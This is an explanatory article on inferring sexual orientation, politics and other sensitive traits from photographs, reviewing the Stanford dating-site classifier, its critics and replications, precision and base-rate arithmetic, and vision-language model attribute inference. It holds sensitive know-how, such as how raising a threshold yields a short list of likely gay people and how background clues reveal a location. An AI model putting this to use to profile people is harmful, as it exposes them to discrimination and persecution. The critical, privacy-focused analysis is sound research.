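# Inferring sexual orientation and other sensitive traits from images with multimodal AI models

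## What is being inferred, and how accuracy is measured

Attribute inference means deducing a fact about a person from material that does not state it. Examples include guessing a stranger's religion from their living room and deciding from a portrait that a man is gay. Vision-language models are AI systems that take images and text together, and in some versions sound, and answer in text. They can attempt the same kind of inference with any picture a user uploads.

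The traits that cause most concern include sexual orientation, religion, political opinions and health. All four are special-category data, which the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, protects most strictly under Article 9. Much of the public argument is about sexual orientation and goes back to a 2017 Stanford University study in which researchers trained software to classify faces from a dating site as gay or straight.

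That argument often conflates three separate questions: whether a model gives an answer, whether the answer is right, and whether a wrong answer does harm. A refusal doesn't show what the model would have guessed, and even a fluent answer may have no evidence behind it. A wrong guess can still be dangerous, since a straight man whom a hostile government believes to be gay faces much the same danger as a gay man.

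### From pixels to an answer

A vision-language model has three parts, according to Vo's textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026): a visual encoder that turns the picture into numbers, a language model that produces text, and a connection that lets the language model use the encoder's output. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the dimensions for Google's Gemma 3, an open-weight model (anyone can download, run and alter it). Its encoder cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64-by-64 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide, and converts each of the 4,096 patches into a list of numbers. Averaging over neighbouring patches reduces the 4,096 lists to 256. A further layer translates these into the numerical format that the language model uses for words, and the resulting "visual tokens" go into the prompt alongside the user's question. Most current large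 models follow this general plan, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on model efficiency.

The language model then writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. With v for the visual tokens and t₁ to tₙ for the text, the probability of a whole answer is

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = p(t₁ | v) × p(t₂ | t₁, v) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v)

At every step, the model computes how likely each possible next token is, given the picture and all the text so far, then picks one and moves on to the next step.

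The model uses that same procedure, which has no step specific to sexual orientation, when a user asks whether the man in a photograph is gay. It answers "yes" when "yes" is a likely continuation, based on regularities it absorbed from the millions or billions of image-text pairs in its training data. Some of those regularities hold in the world, while others probably reflect only how people on the internet write captions, and the output doesn't show which kind produced it. Vo warns that these models can reproduce the social and cultural biases of their training data and confidently give wrong descriptions.

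A model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other answer, by producing a likely continuation. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes refusal training as a separate stage in which developers train the model to turn down requests that would lead to harmful output. After this stage, "I can't tell" is also a likely continuation, whatever the model might otherwise have produced. A refusal can still suggest an answer. In one example from *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), the model's output called it impossible to determine orientation from the two photographs, then added that one of them had features "often associated with the LGBTQ community".

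A classifier for a single trait works differently. Howard (2017), a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, described how the Stanford classifier was built. A face-recognition network turned each cropped photograph into 4,096 numbers (the match with Gemma's patches is a coincidence), a standard technique compressed those to 500, and a simple regression found the weighting of these that best matched the label, gay or not. The researchers needed tens of thousands of labelled photographs, and the finished classifier only takes a face and returns a score. A vision-language model needs no labelled examples of the trait from its user, and it accepts any question and returns words. This makes it far more flexible but, for reasons given below, makes its accuracy harder to measure.

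### Identifying, describing, inferring

The term "face recognition" is often used for several tasks. Identification establishes who someone is. The Stanford researchers Kosinski and Wang explain in *Author Note* that facial recognition software reduces a face to a set of numbers and compares them across images to find the same face again. Description reports what is visible, such as a man of about thirty, glasses, a kitchen, and a rainbow magnet on the fridge. Inference draws a further conclusion from what is visible, such as that the man is gay. Anyone can check a description by looking at the picture again, but checking an inference requires information from outside the picture.

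These categories overlap, though. Kosinski and Wang argue that the numbers computed to identify a face already contain information about orientation, so software built for identification can also be used to infer orientation. Identification can also be mistaken for inference. A model that recognises an openly gay actor can repeat what newspapers have written about him, so celebrities are poor test material for whether a model can infer orientation from a face. Captions raise a similar problem. If a man posts a picture with the words "my husband and I", a model that reports he is married to a man is getting that from the caption rather than inferring it from his appearance.

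The clues for a real inference can come from the face or from what surrounds it, including rooms, objects, companions and accompanying text. Tömekçe and colleagues studied the surroundings. In their opening example GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, recognised a Green Bay Packers logo on a dormitory wall and placed the occupant in Wisconsin. They built their test mostly from pictures without people, and only 9.7% of the labels came from images that showed any part of a person. GPT-4V was right on 88.9% of those labels and 76.4% of the rest. This gap may overstate how much seeing a person helps, because 31 of the 54 labels in the smaller group were for sex and age, which a partial view of a person often reveals directly. The more informative result is that accuracy was only 12.5 percentage points lower when no part of a person was visible.

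Inferences from faces and from surroundings need different tests because they fail in different ways. A tester can paint over a contextual clue, such as a logo, and see whether the answer changes. The effect of the face itself is much harder to isolate, because a photograph of it also captures make-up, glasses, lighting and camera angle, which cropping does not remove. Leuner (2018), in *A Replication Study*, blurred dating-site portraits so heavily that little remained beyond the main colours of the face and its immediate background. A model trained on the blurred images still scored 63% for men and 72% for women, compared with 68% and 77% for a deep neural network using the sharp images.

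To attribute a model's accuracy to the shape of the face, researchers have to hold all those presentation cues constant. Howard asks whether it makes any difference to a person whom a government might profile if the model relied on grooming, expression or bone structure. The distinction matters very little for privacy, but a great deal for claims about biology or claims that the method will work on passport photographs.

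### What counts as the right answer

Studies differ in where they get the correct answers used to score a model's guesses. Tömekçe and colleagues labelled their pictures themselves, using only the image and web searches, and then dropped any label that the poster's last 100 comments contradicted. This method suits a study of visual clues, but the best model's 77.6% accuracy measures agreement with careful human readers, on pictures in which those readers had already found clues to a trait. It does not measure how often an ordinary holiday snap reveals one. Sexual orientation was not among the eight attributes tested, which included location, income and marital status.

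The natural standard for orientation is the self-reported label, since nobody else is in a better position to know. But people can truthfully report different things depending on the question. The National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), a report on how American surveys should ask, separates attraction (whom a person desires), behaviour (whom they have sex with) and identity (which word they use for themselves). For example, a celibate man can identify as gay.

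Many people report same-sex attraction or experience without identifying as lesbian, gay or bisexual. *Sexual identity, attraction and behaviour in Britain* (Geary, Tanton and colleagues, 2018) used a national survey of 15,162 people aged 16 to 74, interviewed from 2010 to 2012. About 2.5% of men and 2.4% of women identified as lesbian, gay or bisexual, but 5.5% of men and 6.1% of women had ever had sex with someone of the same sex, and 6.5% of men and 11.5% of women reported some same-sex attraction. Among those who had had sex with someone of the same sex in the previous five years, 28% of men and 45% of women identified as heterosexual.

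Surveys elsewhere differ on the size of the mismatch between identity and attraction. In *Prevalence of Sexual Orientation Across 28 Nations*, 90.7% of women on average identified as heterosexual, but only 66.2% reported being predominantly not attracted to women. The corresponding figures for men were 90.0% and 82.6%. *Mainly heterosexual, bisexual, or other?*, an analysis of adolescents and older adults, found a much closer match among people who identified as heterosexual, with 94.5% of the older adults in that group reporting only opposite-sex attraction. Question wording and sampling probably explain part of the difference. Because so many people identify as heterosexual, even the remaining 5.5% can easily outnumber an entire sexual minority group.

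If a man has sex with men but calls himself straight, a model that labels him gay is wrong by identity and roughly right by behaviour. Which standard to use depends on the harm one is concerned about. The National Academies recommend asking about identity, partly because it is the dimension most consistently tied to discrimination. Where the law punishes sexual acts, the authorities may be more interested in behaviour. Self-report also misses the people whom exposure would hurt most. Someone who conceals a same-sex attraction from everyone will be recorded as straight in the test data, so a model that guesses otherwise will be marked wrong.

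Labels can also come from dating sites. According to Howard, the Stanford researchers labeled each person by the preference listed in their profile. This label is self-reported, but it records what a user was looking for on one website.

Most face studies then sort the answers into two categories, gay and straight. Bisexual people are the largest group this leaves out. In Gallup's *LGBTQ+ Identification Holds at 9% in U.S.*, based on more than 13,000 telephone interviews from 2025, they make up more than half of LGBTQ+ adults and 5.3% of all adults, while gay men and lesbians each make up between 1% and 2% of all adults. The two categories also don't fit people who call themselves queer, pansexual or asexual, or anyone whose answer has changed.

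Kosinski and Wang concede that they did not study bisexual people, but argue that their result is still valid because they showed that software can tell gay people from straight people. They add that if some bisexual people had slipped into the two groups, removing them would probably raise the score. This seems a fair defence of the experiment, but it is less helpful for judging real-world use, where the software will be applied to many bisexual people and will have to label each of them gay or straight. Leuner reports a proposal from the statistician Andrew Gelman and colleagues to add a third output for cases in which the classifier is unsure, which would at least make the uncertainty visible.

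### From a score to a precision

A classifier gives each person a score and flags those who score above a chosen threshold. Once the labels are settled, accuracy at that threshold can be measured by sensitivity, the share of people with the trait whom the classifier flags, and specificity, the share of people without the trait whom it does not flag. Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity.

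AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarizes a classifier's performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that the classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The headline figure for the Stanford classifier, 91% for men with five photographs each, was an AUC, and Howard calls it quite misleading to present such a number as "accuracy". An AUC of 0.91 means that, given one gay man and one straight man, the classifier would correctly pick which is which 91% of the time, but nobody meets people in such pairs in practice.

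Outside the game, what a flagged person needs to know is the precision: of all the people the classifier flags, how many really have the trait? That depends on the base rate, the share of the population with the trait. Ying, Maguire and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data*, give the formula, which is the same for an eye disease as for anything else. With Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and P for the base rate,

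precision = (Se × P) / (Se × P + (1 − Sp) × (1 − P))

In a group of 10,000 people where 5% have the trait, a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would correctly flag 400 of the 500 people who have it. It would also wrongly flag a fifth of the 9,500 people who don't, or 1,900 people. Only 400 of its 2,300 flags would be correct, a precision of about 17%.

Overall accuracy does not show this. The classifier is correct for 8,000 of the 10,000 people, or 80%. A rule that labels everyone straight would be correct for 95% but would identify none of the people who aren't straight. The table shows the same classifier at different base rates.

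| Base rate | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 240 | 1,940 | 11% |
| 5% | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| 10% | 800 | 1,800 | 31% |
| 23% | 1,840 | 1,540 | 54% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 80% |

The 3%, 10% and 23% rows roughly match the shares of Americans over 50, aged 30 to 49, and under 30 who identify as LGBTQ+ in Gallup's surveys. These figures include transgender people, so they are only a proxy for sexual orientation. Research papers tend to use the 50% base rate because a test set with equal numbers of gay and straight people is convenient to work with. Ying and colleagues warn against calculating precision directly from such a sample. It should instead be calculated with the formula, using the study's sensitivity and specificity and a base rate from another source.

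AUC does not change with the base rate, so it does not show how precision falls when a trait is rare. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated one classifier on two populations, using the same threshold in both. Precision was 0.87 with one positive for every nine negatives, and 0.39 with one for every 99. They consider AUC's stability an advantage, and it is one for comparing classifiers, but AUC does not measure how likely a flagged person is to have the trait.

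People also give too little weight to base rates when they guess sexual orientation from photographs. Leuner describes an experiment by the psychologists Olivola and Todorov in which participants assumed that 90% of people are heterosexual but guessed "heterosexual" only 60% of the time when shown photographs.

A user can raise precision by flagging only the people with the highest scores. If scores in both groups of the worked example follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC is about 0.88. Raising the threshold until specificity reaches 98% cuts sensitivity to about 36%. The classifier then flags about 178 people correctly and 190 wrongly, and precision rises from 17% to 48%. At a specificity of 99.5%, it flags about 93 correctly and 48 wrongly, for a precision of 66%, but misses more than four-fifths of the people with the trait. Kosinski and Wang report the same pattern for an AUC of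 0.91. In a group of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, 47 of the 100 highest scorers were gay, as were 23 of the top 30 and nine of the top ten.

Low precision across a whole population is therefore only partly reassuring, because it does not protect people from an organisation that wants a short list and does not mind missing most of its targets. However, the formula treats sensitivity and specificity as fixed, when they hold only for people and pictures like those in the study. Howard points out that the main Stanford result covers profiles from a single dating site, of people whom untrained workers had judged to be adult and white. Sensitivity and specificity could both be lower on other photographs, which would also lower precision.

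If a vision-language model outputs only "gay" or "straight", the user has no score on which to set a threshold. The model then has a single combination of sensitivity and specificity, which may change with the wording of the question in ways that are hard to predict. With an open-weight model, a tester can use the probabilities of the possible next tokens as scores. Otherwise, the useful figures are the percentage of gay people the model labels "gay" and the percentage of straight people it labels "gay", neither of which can be worked out from a single accuracy percentage.

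## Classifiers trained on faces, and what they picked up

### The dating-site study

Wang and Kosinski's *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (2018) reports that software could tell gay from straight people by their faces much better than human judges could. The Stanford study first appeared online in September 2017, and the final version came out in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*.

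The photographs came from public profiles on an American dating website. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, the researchers kept only images showing a single face, large and clear enough to analyse. This left 35,326 pictures of 14,776 people, with gay and straight men and women in equal numbers. News reports give different sizes for the study because some use the number of photographs before filtering. MIT Technology Review's *Facial recognition is getting incredibly powerful and ever more controversial* (2017), for instance, gave the size of the training set as 130,741 images, but that is the number of men's photographs before filtering.

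The sample left out bisexual people and anyone who was not white. People who hide their orientation were also missing or mislabelled, and they have good reason to present themselves differently from openly gay people looking for a date.

The classifier used a ready-made face-recognition network called VGG-Face. Its developers had trained it to recognise 2,622 celebrities from a million photographs, as Leuner explains. With its last layer removed, which picks the celebrity, the network outputs the 4,096 numbers that went into the regression. Wang and Kosinski did not retrain the network, and they later used this as one of their main arguments that the classifier relied on the face itself.

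With one photograph of each person, the classifier's published scores were 81% for men and 71% for women, though some summaries give 74% for women. With five photographs per person, the scores rose to 91% and 83%. Human judges scored 61% for men and 54% for women. They are fairly compared with the single-photograph classifier, which scored 20 points higher for men and 17 points higher for women.

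Extra photographs help because the quirks of a single picture, such as a shadow or an odd expression, partly cancel out, leaving the features that stay the same across pictures. These include both bone structure and habits. For example, a man who likes how he looks in glasses may well wear them in all five pictures.

### What "81%" means

All these figures are AUCs, so the 81% is the share of pairs ranked correctly. The classifier would label a smaller share of individual men correctly. If its scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 81% corresponds to about 73% correct labels in a sample that is half gay, even with the best threshold. The 71% for women corresponds to about 65%.

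Kosinski and Wang have themselves mixed up the two measures. In their notes on the paper, they discuss the complaint that labelling everyone straight would be more accurate than their classifier. They agree, saying that their best model had an accuracy of 91% and the simple rule would be right for about 93% of people. But the 91% is a share of pairs, not people, so it can't be usefully compared with the 93%. They make a better point next, that someone looking for gay men cares only about how far the classifier narrows the search, not about its overall accuracy.

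Kosinski and Wang used their classifier to rank 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, by how likely they were to be gay. The top 100 included 47 gay men, compared with the seven expected by chance. The top ten included about 13 times as many gay men as expected by chance. Kosinski and Wang point out that even a perfect classifier would have made 30 mistakes in its top 100, since only 70 of the men were gay.

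This example assumes five photographs of each man and a base rate of 7%. With half that base rate and the same cut-off score, precision would fall from 47% to about 30%.

Kosinski and Wang compare their classifier's accuracy to that of mammograms, which they put at 85%. The comparison fairly describes how well each separates two groups, but a woman with a suspicious mammogram can have a biopsy, which usually settles the question. There is no equivalent test to show that software has wrongly labelled a man gay.

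### Hormones or habits

Wang and Kosinski suggested that prenatal hormone theory could explain what the software had found. According to this theory, gay men had unusually low exposure to androgens (male hormones) in the womb, and lesbians had unusually high exposure. Androgens affect both the brain and the face, so the theory predicts that gay men's faces will be slightly feminine on average and lesbians' faces slightly masculine.

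To look for this pattern, the researchers averaged the faces the classifier ranked most likely to be gay and those it ranked most likely to be straight. The gay male composite had a narrower jaw, a longer nose, a larger forehead and less facial hair than the straight male one. The lesbian composite had a larger jaw and a smaller forehead than the straight female one. Because these composites combine the most extreme cases, they exaggerate any difference between typical gay and straight faces.

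Wang and Kosinski have given different accounts of how much this theory matters to their work. In their abstract, they wrote that the findings "advance our understanding of the origins of sexual orientation", but in later notes they insisted that they never designed the study to explore those origins. In the notes, they use the theory mainly to support the classifier, arguing that software is probably measuring something real if it finds the differences a respected theory predicts.

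The abstract also contains a result that fits the theory poorly. Models that scored faces only for gender detected gay men with 57% accuracy and gay women with 58%. If gender-atypical faces were the main signal, these scores should have been much closer to the full classifier's 81% and 71%. The full classifier must have relied mostly on something else, or at least on something the gender models did not measure.

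In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Google researchers Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell and Princeton psychologist Todorov suggest that the classifier picked up on makeup and glasses. They point out that the average straight woman in the composites seems to be wearing eyeshadow and the average lesbian does not. The gay composites show traces of glasses, which seem to be absent from the straight ones.

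They then surveyed 8,000 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with 77 yes-or-no questions about appearance, habits and orientation. Straight women wore more make-up than lesbians, and gay people of both sexes wore glasses more often. Eyesight didn't seem to explain the difference in glasses, since women attracted to women reported vision defects about as often as other women. But they wore contact lenses less and liked themselves in glasses more.

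The survey also offered simpler explanations for two features that Wang and Kosinski had linked to hormones, the gay male composite's fainter beard and the straight male composite's darker skin. Straight men under 31 were 75% more likely than same-sex-attracted men of that age to have a beard, goatee or moustache, but the difference disappeared among men in their forties, which suggests fashion was the cause. The paper had tentatively connected the darker skin to testosterone, but straight men were also 29% more likely to work outdoors, so sun exposure could explain it.

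Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used such cues to do the classifier's task of telling which woman in a pair was lesbian and which was straight. They guessed that the woman who wore eyeshadow was straight, and flipped a coin if both or neither did. This rule was right 63% of the time. A simple model that added six more questions about make-up, hair length, glasses and outdoor work was right 70% of the time, compared with 71% for the face classifier on women.

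The survey also found that about 2% of lesbians were over six feet tall, compared with 0.5% of straight women. But guessing that the taller woman in each pair was the lesbian was right only 51% of the time, so a real physical difference between two groups can be almost useless for telling their members apart.

The 70% result shows that presentation contains enough information to match the classifier, but not that the classifier used that information. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also report this figure only for women. The classifier's score was ten points higher for men, and make-up presumably matters less for them.

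They attribute the apparent differences in face shape to camera angle. A selfie taken from below enlarges the chin, shortens the nose and shrinks the forehead, while one taken from above does the reverse. If straight men tend to hold the camera low and straight women high, their faces will seem to differ in shape from those of gay people who hold it at eye level. The composites fit this explanation, since the nostrils are more visible in the straight man than in the gay man, and in the lesbian than in the straight woman.

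### The researchers' replies

Kosinski and Wang accept that gay and straight people in their photographs differed in grooming. They add examples of their own, such as baseball caps, which straight men and lesbians wore more often and which left a shadow on the foreheads in the composites. But they dispute that grooming explains the whole result.

Their main argument is that the network's output should reflect fixed features, and not changes in expression, lighting or pose, because its developers trained it to recognise the same person across different pictures. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues answer with experiments on the same network by Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand. White could use the network's output to tell smiling from neutral faces 92% of the time, and to pick out every head turned to the right among 576 test images. The output therefore retains a good deal of information about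 expression and pose.

Kosinski and Wang also tested the classifier on Facebook photographs, where it did about as well as on dating profiles. This counts against the idea that it had merely learned the conventions of one dating site. It is weaker evidence that the classifier wasn't relying on how people present themselves, because people choose their Facebook pictures too. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite a study in which people identified gay men with about 58% accuracy from Facebook pictures, but only 52% when the men's friends had posted the pictures.

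Another reply is that the dating photographs can't have been especially revealing, because human judges did no better on them than judges in earlier studies had done on standardised laboratory portraits. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues read the earlier research differently, citing studies in which judges did no better than chance once researchers controlled pose, lighting, glasses and make-up. If those studies are right, a score of 61% on dating photographs is evidence that those photographs did reveal something about sexual orientation.

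The best evidence that classifiers use face shape is that one given only the outline of the face reached an AUC of 75% for men and 63% for women. An outline contains no eyeshadow or glasses, but it changes with camera angle and smiling, so differences in angle or expression could still explain the result.

Like Howard, Kosinski and Wang finally reply that the cause hardly matters for privacy. They add that many grooming choices are unconscious, and that a person who wanted to remove every revealing sign might have to change how they live. Their critics mostly agree that the privacy concern remains, so the warning doesn't depend on the claim about hormones.

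### Repeating the experiment

Leuner repeated the study with 20,910 photographs from other dating sites. The people in them came from many countries, and most were white or Asian. Leuner built one model to replicate the original classifier and another that used only "landmarks", 83 points that a commercial program places on the outline of the face and on the eyes, eyebrows, nose and mouth. The table compares the AUCs from the two studies.

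| Input | Wang and Kosinski, men | Wang and Kosinski, women | Leuner, men | Leuner, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 81% | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Three photographs | 88% | 76% | 78% | 88% |
| Five photographs | 91% | 83% | not compared | not compared |
| Landmarks only | 85% (five photographs) | 70% (five photographs) | 68% (three photographs) | 81% (three photographs) |

The basic result held up, since both of Leuner's models did clearly better than chance, but the details differed. Wang and Kosinski's software did better on men, while Leuner's did better on women. Leuner suggests the women's scores were higher because the sample included some straight transgender women. The face outline was at least as informative as any other part of the face in the original study, but it was among the least informative in the replication, where the eyes were the most informative. If both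 classifiers had mainly detected the same effect of hormones on bone, one would expect more agreement about where in the face it shows.

Leuner's classifiers may have scored well by recognising which website a photograph came from. All the straight photographs came from one general dating site. It had too few gay users, so Leuner added a site for gay men and another for gay women, which together supplied about nine in ten of the gay photographs downloaded. If the sites compressed or resized images differently, a classifier could use those differences to tell the groups apart. Leuner mentions compression as a possible cue but didn't test for it. This possibility weakens the replication as evidence about faces, and site differences may also have inflated the scores for heavily blurred images.

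Leuner also tried to check the presentation cues directly. For camera angle, sexual orientation correlated with the up-or-down angle of the head at 0.10 for women and 0.03 for men. The differences were small but statistically significant, and they ran in the direction that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had predicted, with straight women favouring higher angles and gay men slightly more inclined to them than straight men. Leuner's conclusion that pose and sexual orientation are not correlated is therefore too strong. Leuner had also removed photographs with steep angles before the test.

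Even so, a correlation of 0.10 would allow a correct guess in only about 56% of pairs, while the classifier reached 77% for women. Among men, sideways head tilt correlated with orientation at 0.16, which would allow a correct guess in about 59% of pairs. Pose could therefore have contributed to the scores, but it is unlikely to explain them alone.

To test the effect of facial hair, Leuner rebuilt the male sample so that exactly half of each group had some. The AUC fell only from 68% to 67%, so the presence of facial hair contributed little to the classifier's performance. Leuner counted short stubble as facial hair and did not examine style, so a classifier could still have learned the difference between a trimmed beard and an untrimmed one.

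The same test for glasses is much less informative than it looks. Leuner ran it only on men, and the same share of gay and straight men in the sample (20%) wore glasses, so there was no difference to remove. Glasses could have mattered most among women, since 20% of gay women and 4% of straight women wore them, but Leuner had too few straight women with glasses to run the test.

Leuner tested all three models, including the one for blurred images, on only six photographs. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell had each posed for two portraits, one styled to look stereotypically straight and the other stereotypically gay, with changes to glasses, camera angle and either facial hair or make-up. Every model gave both portraits of each person the same label. Leuner puts the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 512.

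That calculation wrongly treats the models as independent and each label as a coin flip. Two pictures of the same person resemble each other, and a face-recognition network is designed to give them similar numbers. A score can also change considerably without crossing the threshold between "straight" and "gay". At most, the test suggests that changing glasses and camera angle won't reliably fool such a classifier.

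*Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (Dawei Wang, 2022) provides stronger evidence that classifiers pick up on how people present themselves. Gay people were more likely than straight people to wear glasses in their dating pictures, and gay men uploaded brighter images than straight men did. Wang covered more and more of each image until only a thin border of background remained, and a classifier could still predict orientation from the border significantly better than chance. It could also do so from three numbers, the average brightness of the red, green and blue in the picture.

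A strip of background contains no jaw or forehead, so hormones can't have shaped it. Better-than-chance prediction from the strip therefore shows that at least some of the signal lies outside the face. It doesn't show that all of the signal does, because accuracy above chance may still be far below the accuracy for a full face. Kosinski and Wang list this study as a successful replication of theirs. That is accurate for prediction, but the study's findings support their critics' explanation.

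These experiments are strong evidence that software can predict orientation from self-posted photographs with moderate success, and that how people present themselves is part of the reason. They don't establish whether face shape also contributes. Settling that would require portraits taken under identical conditions, and all three studies used pictures that people had chosen themselves.

*Physiognomy Revisited*, from October 2026, cites the critics' argument that such classifiers often pick up cultural habits of presentation. Its experiments use AI-generated faces, which have no true sexual orientation, so the results are evidence about stereotypes in image models. Wang and Kosinski have posted anonymised data and code from the original study for re-analysis.

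### Political orientation, with the make-up removed

Kosinski has since run a controlled experiment of this kind, but on political orientation. It followed his much larger study of ordinary profile pictures, *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021), which used photographs of 1,085,795 people from Facebook and a dating site in the United States, Canada and Britain. Given one conservative and one liberal, the classifier picked the conservative 72% of the time. People are right about 55% of the time in similar tasks, and predictions from a 100-question personality test were right 66% of the time.

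Some of the classifier's accuracy at predicting political orientation came from age, sex and ethnicity, which are visible in a face and related to politics. When Kosinski compared only people who matched on all three, accuracy fell by about 3.5 percentage points on average. The task was also easier than it would be in practice, because the study left out about half of the dating site's users, who had described themselves as centrist or undecided or chosen some other label.

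Kosinski also tested cues other than face shape. Head angle alone predicted political orientation with 58% accuracy, and expression alone with 57%. Liberals tended to face the camera more directly and to look more surprised and less disgusted. Combining these cues with glasses and facial hair raised accuracy to 59%, well below the full classifier's 73% on the same Facebook pictures. Kosinski grants that better measurements of these temporary features might account for the whole effect, and that the result doesn't imply any innate difference between liberal and conservative faces.

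In the later experiment, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023) tried to remove these cues before taking the pictures. For *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images*, they photographed volunteers at a private American university and analysed 591 of them. Participants put on a black T-shirt, took off their jewellery, shaved off any facial hair and tied back their hair. They wiped their faces until a fresh wipe came away clean. For the photograph, they sat upright, looked straight into the camera and relaxed their faces. The researchers cropped each picture to the face and used a facial recognition network to turn it into 256 numbers.

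The researchers used a regression on these numbers to predict each participant's score on a five-question political scale, fitting the model to all the other participants. To exclude the influence of age, sex and ethnicity, they first subtracted what those traits could predict, then tested how well the face predicted the remainder. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Age, sex and ethnicity alone gave a correlation of 0.23, and adding the face raised it to 0.31.

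Kosinski and colleagues compare the model's correlation of 0.22 with political scores to the correlation of 0.20 between job interviews and later success at work. But a correlation of 0.22 means that the face accounts for only about 5% of the variation in political scores (0.22 squared). The model's typical error was only 2.4% smaller than the error from guessing the average score for everyone. For telling which person in a pair is liberal and which is conservative, a correlation of this size corresponds to roughly 62% or 63% correct, compared with 72% for the profile pictures.

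The researchers suggest that the classifier performed worse than it had on profile pictures because the controlled study provided far fewer faces for training and removed most of the self-presentation. These data can't show how much each factor contributed.

The paper's claim that people can do the task equally well is weaker. Kosinski and colleagues showed the portraits to 1,026 online raters and found a correlation of only 0.02 for a single rating. The reported 0.21 comes from averaging 11 ratings per face, which was possible for only 145 of the faces. With 12 ratings the correlation was 0.16, and with 13 it was 0.02. The researchers attribute the decline to the shrinking number of faces, which is reasonable, but the same instability makes the 0.21 peak unreliable.

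The algorithm's result has better support. The researchers applied a model trained on the white students to the official portraits of 3,401 politicians in the United States, Britain and Canada. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.13 with whether a politician's party was on the left or the right, which is equivalent to telling a politician on one side from one on the other in about 57% of pairs. The effect was weak, but it appeared in all three countries, in both sexes, and in both smiling and unsmiling faces. Politicians are an imperfect test because voters on each side may prefer candidates who look a certain way, as Kosinski and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss earlier research.

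Only one of the facial measurements examined had a clear link to politics after adjusting for age and sex. Liberals tended to have smaller lower faces, with a correlation of 0.14. Skin colour, eye colour and leftover traces of expression did not predict politics. The network also relied on the area around the eyes and eyebrows, where some signs of grooming may have remained, since removing cosmetics does not undo plucking.

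Even a true link between face shape and political views need not be innate. Kosinski and colleagues describe three ways it could arise. People may treat someone with a large jaw as dominant until he becomes so, and dominance correlates with conservatism. Genes, hormones or upbringing may affect both the face and political views. Or a person's character may slowly change the face through diet, smoking, sun exposure and habitual expressions, although the participants' average age of 22 left little time for that.

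The experiment makes it harder to assume that nothing about a person can remain visible once researchers remove make-up, hair and pose, but it doesn't show that sexual orientation remains visible. Politics and sexual orientation have different causes and different relationships to appearance, so a weak signal for one is little evidence of the size of any signal for the other. If the political result is any guide, though, a classifier that scores well on dating photographs would likely do considerably worse on portraits taken under controlled conditions. Passport pictures allow less choice of pose and expression than dating profiles, so accuracy on them would probably fall somewhere in between.

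### Junk science or a warning

The public reaction began in 2017, before most of these tests existed. After *The Economist* reported the study, two American gay rights organisations, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, issued a joint press release calling it "junk science", according to KQED. The release's title, which Leuner cites, also called the paper "dangerous" and "flawed". Both can be true, because wrong guesses can also be dangerous.

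Kosinski and Wang called the release irresponsible and said they had meant their paper as a warning. By their account, they came across the effect by accident while looking for signs of personality in profile pictures, found it disturbing and spent a long time considering whether to publish. They decided that gay people and policymakers needed to know about a risk that companies and governments already understood, and cited patents on similar methods as evidence. They also argued that they had not helped anyone with bad intentions, since they used public photographs, existing software and standard statistics.

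Kosinski and Wang had some reason to think a warning could work. Kosinski's earlier research had shown that Facebook "likes" could reveal intimate traits, and they report that Facebook stopped making likes public by default within weeks after the research was published in 2013. But faces are harder to hide than likes, and no company can protect the billions of photographs already in circulation by changing a setting.

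Leuner reports that Todorov, who co-wrote the camera-angle critique, argued that talk of reading character from faces might encourage repressive governments to try it, whether or not the software works. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also complained that much of the debate over ethics had assumed the science was sound. They objected to Kosinski's claims that software would soon measure intelligence and criminal inclinations from faces, which they saw as a revival of physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character by appearance.

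"Junk science" is a reasonable label for some of those broader claims, and the hormone explanation remains unproven. The label does not fit the central prediction result, which later researchers reproduced with other photographs. But if the aim was to warn people, reporting 91% accuracy was a poor way to do it, because a government that accepted that figure uncritically would be far too confident in its list of suspects.

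The researchers also disagree about how to respond to the warning. Kosinski and Wang doubt that even the best privacy laws can stop hackers or foreign intelligence services, and conclude that the safety of gay people depends more on human rights and tolerance than on secrecy. Blurring a picture or covering the face does not reliably remove the signal, so people can't protect themselves. Dawei Wang, who puts more faith in regulation, argues that the responsibility should therefore move to companies and governments.

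## Benchmarks of what vision-language models infer from everyday pictures

The face classifiers worked from a cropped face, whereas a vision-language model receives the whole picture, and the background often contains stronger evidence than the person does. Tömekçe and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a kitchen. GPT-4V judged from the appliances that the owner probably lived in the United States, and it picked out a document that was too small to read. Given an enlarged crop, it recognised a Colorado tax form and answered "Colorado", which it could not have inferred from the owner's face.

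The value of a clue depends on how much more common it is among people with the trait than among people without it. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds:

odds after seeing the clue = odds before × (share of people with the trait who show the clue ÷ share of people without the trait who show it)

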